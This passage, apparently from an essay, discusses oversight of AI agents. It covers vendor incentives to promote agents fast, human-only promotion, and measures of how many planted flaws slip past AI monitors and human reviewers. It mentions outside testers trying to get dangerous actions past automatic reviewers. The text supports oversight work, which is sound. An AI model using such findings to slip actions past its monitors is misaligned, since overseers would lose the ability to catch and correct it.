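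Failures also hurt vendors, and OpenClaw's developers changed their stop control soon after Yue's story spread. But a wrong date in a private email won't attract public attention. When mistakes are small and frequent, the vendor benefits from fast promotion while the user suffers most of the harm.

Some limits on the vendor would help. In Weber and Taneja's design, the software can demote an agent by itself, but only a person can promote one. The user should also be able to export her record and recalculate the bound, so that a vendor can't quietly lower the threshold. Vendors could also publish how many planted errors get past their customers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers' own agents, the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch. As of November 2026, outside testers had tried to get dangerous actions past Anthropic's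 and OpenAI's automatic reviewers, but nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what those systems pass to them.
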